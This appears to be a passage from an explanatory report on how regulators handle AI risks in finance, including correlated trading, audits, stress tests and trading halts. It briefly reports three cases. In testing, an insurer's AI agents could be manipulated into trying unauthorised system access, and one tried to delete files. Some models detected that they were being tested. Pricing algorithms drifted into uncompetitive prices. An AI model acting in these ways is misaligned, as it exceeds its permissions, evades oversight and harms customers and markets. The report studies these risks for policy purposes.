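FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, reminded them in its 2026 oversight report that they are responsible for advice they give with AI, just as they are for advice from their staff. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reports that FINRA wants firms to supervise AI-enabled dealings with clients as rigorously as any others. FINRA also warned that tools relying on limited or outdated data can give skewed answers. The report creates no new rules, but brokers' duties to supervise their staff and communicate fairly are binding.

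Other regulators have taken the same approach. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said that existing binding rules require investment firms to act in their clients' best interests whatever tools they use, including chatbots that staff use without permission. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators, issued non-binding guidance in 2021 on testing AI, checking its data and overseeing outside suppliers.

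How well human review works depends heavily on the reviewer. The Financial Stability Board warned in its 2026 consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, that people may trust automated output too readily to supervise it properly. A supervisor who reads one polished note on the pump maker also cannot see that 50 other brokers have approved notes with the same mistake.

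In July 2023 the SEC proposed a tougher rule that would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise, not just disclose, conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. For example, a trading app could not have used its predictions to nudge customers into frequent trades that earned the broker more money. Financial firms objected that the rule defined such software so broadly that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others.

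The withdrawal removed a possible protection against self-serving advice, but the rule would have done little about correlated errors, because an app with no conflict of interest can still give many customers the same wrong answer.

All of this guidance is for regulated firms, but many people ask general-purpose chatbots about investing. In July 2025 Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine, reported that two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, were worried about "vibe trading", in which people let an AI devise and carry out a strategy without examining it closely. The economists, Thiago Fauvrelle and Martin Rohár, warned that AIs trained on similar data could make similar trades, and that these investors might be quicker than professionals to panic. They wanted authorities to look for such weaknesses before a crisis.

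It is unclear how far US investment adviser law covers chatbots. The law has long exempted publishers of general commentary, such as newsletters, but a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person's savings and debts. Regulators can also warn investors directly. At the Atlanta Fed panel, Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, said the SEC had warned people twice that year about financial tips on social media.

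### Watching for shared models

In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board named market correlations as one of four main AI-related vulnerabilities. It also warned that generative AI could help people spread disinformation in markets, but did not list this as a separate vulnerability. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) examined how well authorities could track these risks. The Board received 28 responses to a survey of its members, covering 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

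Few of those authorities collected data on AI-related market correlations. Fewer than half gathered information on AI use every year, and none did so more often. Annual data may be enough to track how many banks use chatbots, but it would not show that funds had recently begun making the same trades.

The Financial Stability Board found that direct measures, such as how AI models interact or perform in stress tests, were unavailable. It suggested substitutes, including counting how many institutions use each popular model and its training data. It also suggested testing whether prices become more volatile or move together more as firms adopt AI, and measuring how much trading AI systems do without human approval.

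A count of models would be the easiest measure to collect but perhaps the least informative. Li and Bandyopadhyay's simulations showed that one model family can place most of the orders even when investors have installed several. A better count would weight each model by how much money follows it and how often it trades. The board also found little evidence that AI-driven correlations had affected markets so far, though authorities that barely monitor such effects would probably miss them.

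In October 2026 the board published the final version of its 12 sound practices for institutions that use AI. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them all, including keeping data accurate, testing systems regularly, maintaining human oversight and managing dependence on outside suppliers. After the consultation, the board added more on AI agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers. In one case study, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete files.

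The practices are voluntary, but the law firm Skadden expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). They are mainly steps for each institution to manage its own risks. Fifty funds could all test the same model carefully, keep good records and have a person approve every trade, and still sell the same shares on the same day. No single fund can see what the other 49 are doing. The board names the danger of such simultaneous selling in its consultation.

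### Are new rules needed?

Most financial authorities and firms want to keep relying on general rules that apply to any technology. The authorities that the Financial Stability Board interviewed planned to do so unless separate AI rules became necessary. GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, supported the sound practices but did not want them to become detailed supervisory requirements. This position is in its members' financial interest because they would have to pay for compliance. But detailed rules could also go out of date quickly, and one written for chatbots in 2023 might not have covered AI agents.

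The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI and recommended stress tests designed for AI-driven market shocks. A stress test normally calculates whether banks could absorb the losses from an imaginary crisis. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation on its behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She wrote that financial firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

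The Bank agreed that stress tests are useful but did not promise a separate one for AI. It is studying how AI could affect the economy and markets, and will use the results to include such outcomes in its wider stress tests. Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock* (2026) had reported a month earlier that these scenarios might include heavy job losses and loan defaults. These serious risks would come from AI's success in the economy, not from false or similar information in markets.

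In its other, more relevant project, the Bank is working with foreign authorities to simulate when AI trading agents would herd and worsen a sell-off. Breeden suggested the work could also explore how to make agents' goals take account of public policy. An agent might, for instance, sell more slowly when prices are falling fast. But a fund whose agent held back while its rivals sold would lose money, so this would probably work only if a rule applied to all funds.

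Britain also has a law that could apply directly to AI companies. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system, and regulators can then oversee the services it provides to the financial sector. MPs wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026, but it had designated none by April, when officials were still gathering evidence. The EU used a similar law to name 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

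This kind of oversight mainly protects against breakdowns. It could help if a popular model went offline or a faulty update spread to every customer. Regulators would find it much harder to use these laws to deal with a model that has no technical fault but gives everyone the same poor forecast.

In a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific committee, Cecchetti and colleagues favoured adapting financial regulation more actively. Their proposals included labels for financial products that use AI, rules making AI suppliers and users bear some of the losses they cause, and changes to banks' capital and liquidity requirements. The committee advises the board, so the report has no legal force. More capital and cash make a bank safer whatever the source of the trouble, which gives the capital and liquidity proposals an advantage over rules on content.

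The disagreement is partly about timing. Oezcan (2025), from the Financial Stability Board's secretariat, said in a presentation that existing frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities but that data gaps need more work. Regulators who wait for better data may write better rules. But correlated trading could be hard to detect before the first bad sell-off, and collecting data on it would cost far less than regulating it. Requiring large funds to report which models place their orders therefore seems a sensible first step, even for people who oppose new limits on AI.

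Official attention in 2026 has gone mainly to cyberattacks. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, called them the most immediate concern about the newest models, according to the Financial Stability Board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). He urged governments to support the safe release of these models. UK Finance (2026), a banking trade body, found a similar emphasis in the Bank's July stability report. Better computer security would also help against false stories by making trusted channels harder to hijack. Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, reports that safe AI adoption will remain on the board's agenda next year.

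### Auditing how alike AI systems trade

Ross and colleagues propose auditing whole populations of AI models for correlated behaviour, in addition to testing each model separately. A supervisor could follow the design of their experiment by giving every large fund's trading system the same imaginary market situations, recording the orders without carrying them out, and measuring how similar the orders were beyond what fundamental value explained. To estimate the danger, the supervisor would also need to weight each system by the money it controls.

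Such an audit could reveal similarities that a list of suppliers would miss, but it would be difficult to run. Funds keep their trading systems secret and change them often. A system might also detect the test, as some models did in Saxena and colleagues' experiment. An audit that tested systems only in calm markets could miss those that behave alike only in a panic.

Past crises might make better test cases. Kedrosky told the Atlanta Fed panel that he had tested models on seven lightly disguised financial crises and scares, from the Great Depression to the period since 2022. The models generally predicted that the serious crises would turn out fine and overreacted to trivial problems. If current trading systems behave the same way, many of them could hold assets too long in a falling market and then have to sell at the same time.

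In another of Kedrosky's simulations, markets began to move together once AI systems that watched the whole market made up about 6 percent of it. He described this research as purely experimental, so regulators could not use 6 percent as a threshold. But the result suggests that an audit should not wait until AI does most of the trading.

If an audit found too much similarity, a regulator might require funds to use a wider range of suppliers. Ross and colleagues doubt that this would address the main cause, but their evidence is weak. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a company does make a difference.

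A rough calculation shows what might be at stake. Suppose the errors of two investors have a correlation of 0.8 if they use the same company's model and 0.6 if they use different companies' models. If everyone uses one company, the variance that remains after averaging many investors' errors is 0.8 times that of a single investor. If they divide evenly among four companies, the average correlation is

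0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.65

The typical error in the average then falls by about 10 percent. A regulator could easily lose this modest gain by forcing funds to use worse models. If the rule raised the variance of each investor's errors by more than 23 percent, the average would be less accurate than before.

Funds also have little reason to diversify voluntarily, since each wants the best available model even if more variety would make the market safer. Ross and colleagues suggest other options, such as training models to behave differently, varying the information they receive, or making firms disclose which models they use. Varying the information seems promising because it also reduces errors from shared sources. A rule about suppliers would not stop every model from receiving the same false headline.

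New rules could also have unexpected results. Thierry Foucault told the Atlanta Fed panel about an experiment in which he and his colleagues let learning algorithms set the price of an asset. The algorithms often settled on uncompetitive prices without being programmed to. The researchers could describe their behavior but found it very hard to predict or explain. Regulators would have the same difficulty predicting how trading agents would respond to a new rule, which is a good reason to test rules in simulations first.

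### Rehearsing for a false story

A company or bank that is slow to deny a forgery gives it more time to do damage. Beall and two colleagues want the SEC and the Financial Stability Board to test how institutions respond to viral rumours about their finances, attacks on their executives and synthetic media. They recommend tabletop exercises, in which managers work through an imaginary crisis and decide what to do at each stage. Two of the three hold posts at QuietWire, a company that works to protect the integrity of information, so they may benefit if regulators adopt the proposal.

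The idea is still reasonable, because an exercise is cheap and can expose simple failures. Suppose a recording appears at 10 a.m. in which a clone of the voice of the pump maker's chief executive says the company cannot pay its debts. An exercise would show whether anyone is authorized to deny it while she is on a plane, whether the exchange has a working phone number for that person, and whether lenders know where to look for a genuine statement. Jakob's hoax lasted as long as it did partly because Nasdaq had to reach Emulex to learn that the release was false.

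A bank's exercise should also include depositors and the central bank. A denial may not persuade large depositors, so managers need to know how quickly they can show evidence of the bank's cash and borrow against its loans. Breeden mentioned plans to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, and the industry has prepared two in which attackers use new AI tools. She did not mention a rehearsal for a false story that sets off withdrawals.

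No one seems to have tested whether rehearsals shorten real episodes. Regulators could measure this by recording how long each bank takes during an exercise to detect a rumour, establish the facts and publish a denial, then repeating the exercise a year later.

### Do trading halts suit a false story?

Trading halts allow time for a false report to be denied. In the United States, each share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band extends 5 percent above and below that average for large companies and 10 percent for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Regulators introduced these bands after the flash crash of May 2010.

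The bands would probably have limited the damage from the Emulex hoax, in which the share price fell for 16 minutes. With a 10 percent band, the same fall would have triggered about eight pauses and taken at least 40 minutes, although the price can move more than 10 percent when trading reopens. Emulex would have had much longer to expose the fake, and fewer investors would have sold near the bottom.

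Many false stories would not trigger a trading halt. The whole US market pauses only when the S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent since the previous day's close, and the false report about the White House in 2013 moved the index by about 1 percent. The market-wide halt also applies only to falls, so it could not have interrupted the rise after the false tariff headline of April 2025. Tencent's fall of 6.3 percent in February 2026 was too small to trigger Hong Kong's mechanism, which requires a move of 10 percent within five minutes for the largest companies.

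Exchanges can also halt trading in a single share while they wait for news, whatever its price has done. This suits forgeries better than a halt triggered by price moves, because the exchange is responding to the doubtful story itself. But someone has to notice the story quickly, and if exchanges halted trading after every rumour, forgers could use cheap AI content to stop trading in any share they liked.

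Halts work much less well when the bad news is true or nobody can disprove it. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide halts stopped US trading on four days. On three of them, the S&P 500 closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Investors may also sell earlier to avoid being trapped by a halt. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after it had closed the market early twice. Many observers blamed the halt for speeding up the selling.

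Halting trading in one share can also disrupt trading in others. A fund that owes its lender cash but cannot sell the halted share may sell something else. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in several hundred shares and exchange-traded funds, which are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. Traders then struggled to value those funds because some of the shares the funds held were not trading.

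A trading halt also leaves a fund's debts unchanged. A five-minute pause is long enough to correct a fake headline, but it won't rescue a fund that has lost most of its capital. According to the Financial Stability Board, Bailey warned in August 2026 that growing use of borrowed money in share and bond markets could amplify a fall. Limits on borrowing would have to be in place before the fall.

Banks have no equivalent of a trading halt. A bank that stopped paying depositors for an hour to deny a rumour would probably convince them that the rumour was true. Banks therefore have to keep paying, with help from the central bank if necessary, and rely on deposit insurance to keep smaller customers from leaving. If a bank fails anyway, the authorities may need public money to keep it running while they restructure or sell it. Basar reports that a Financial Stability Board review in October 2026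 found gaps in countries' arrangements for providing that money.
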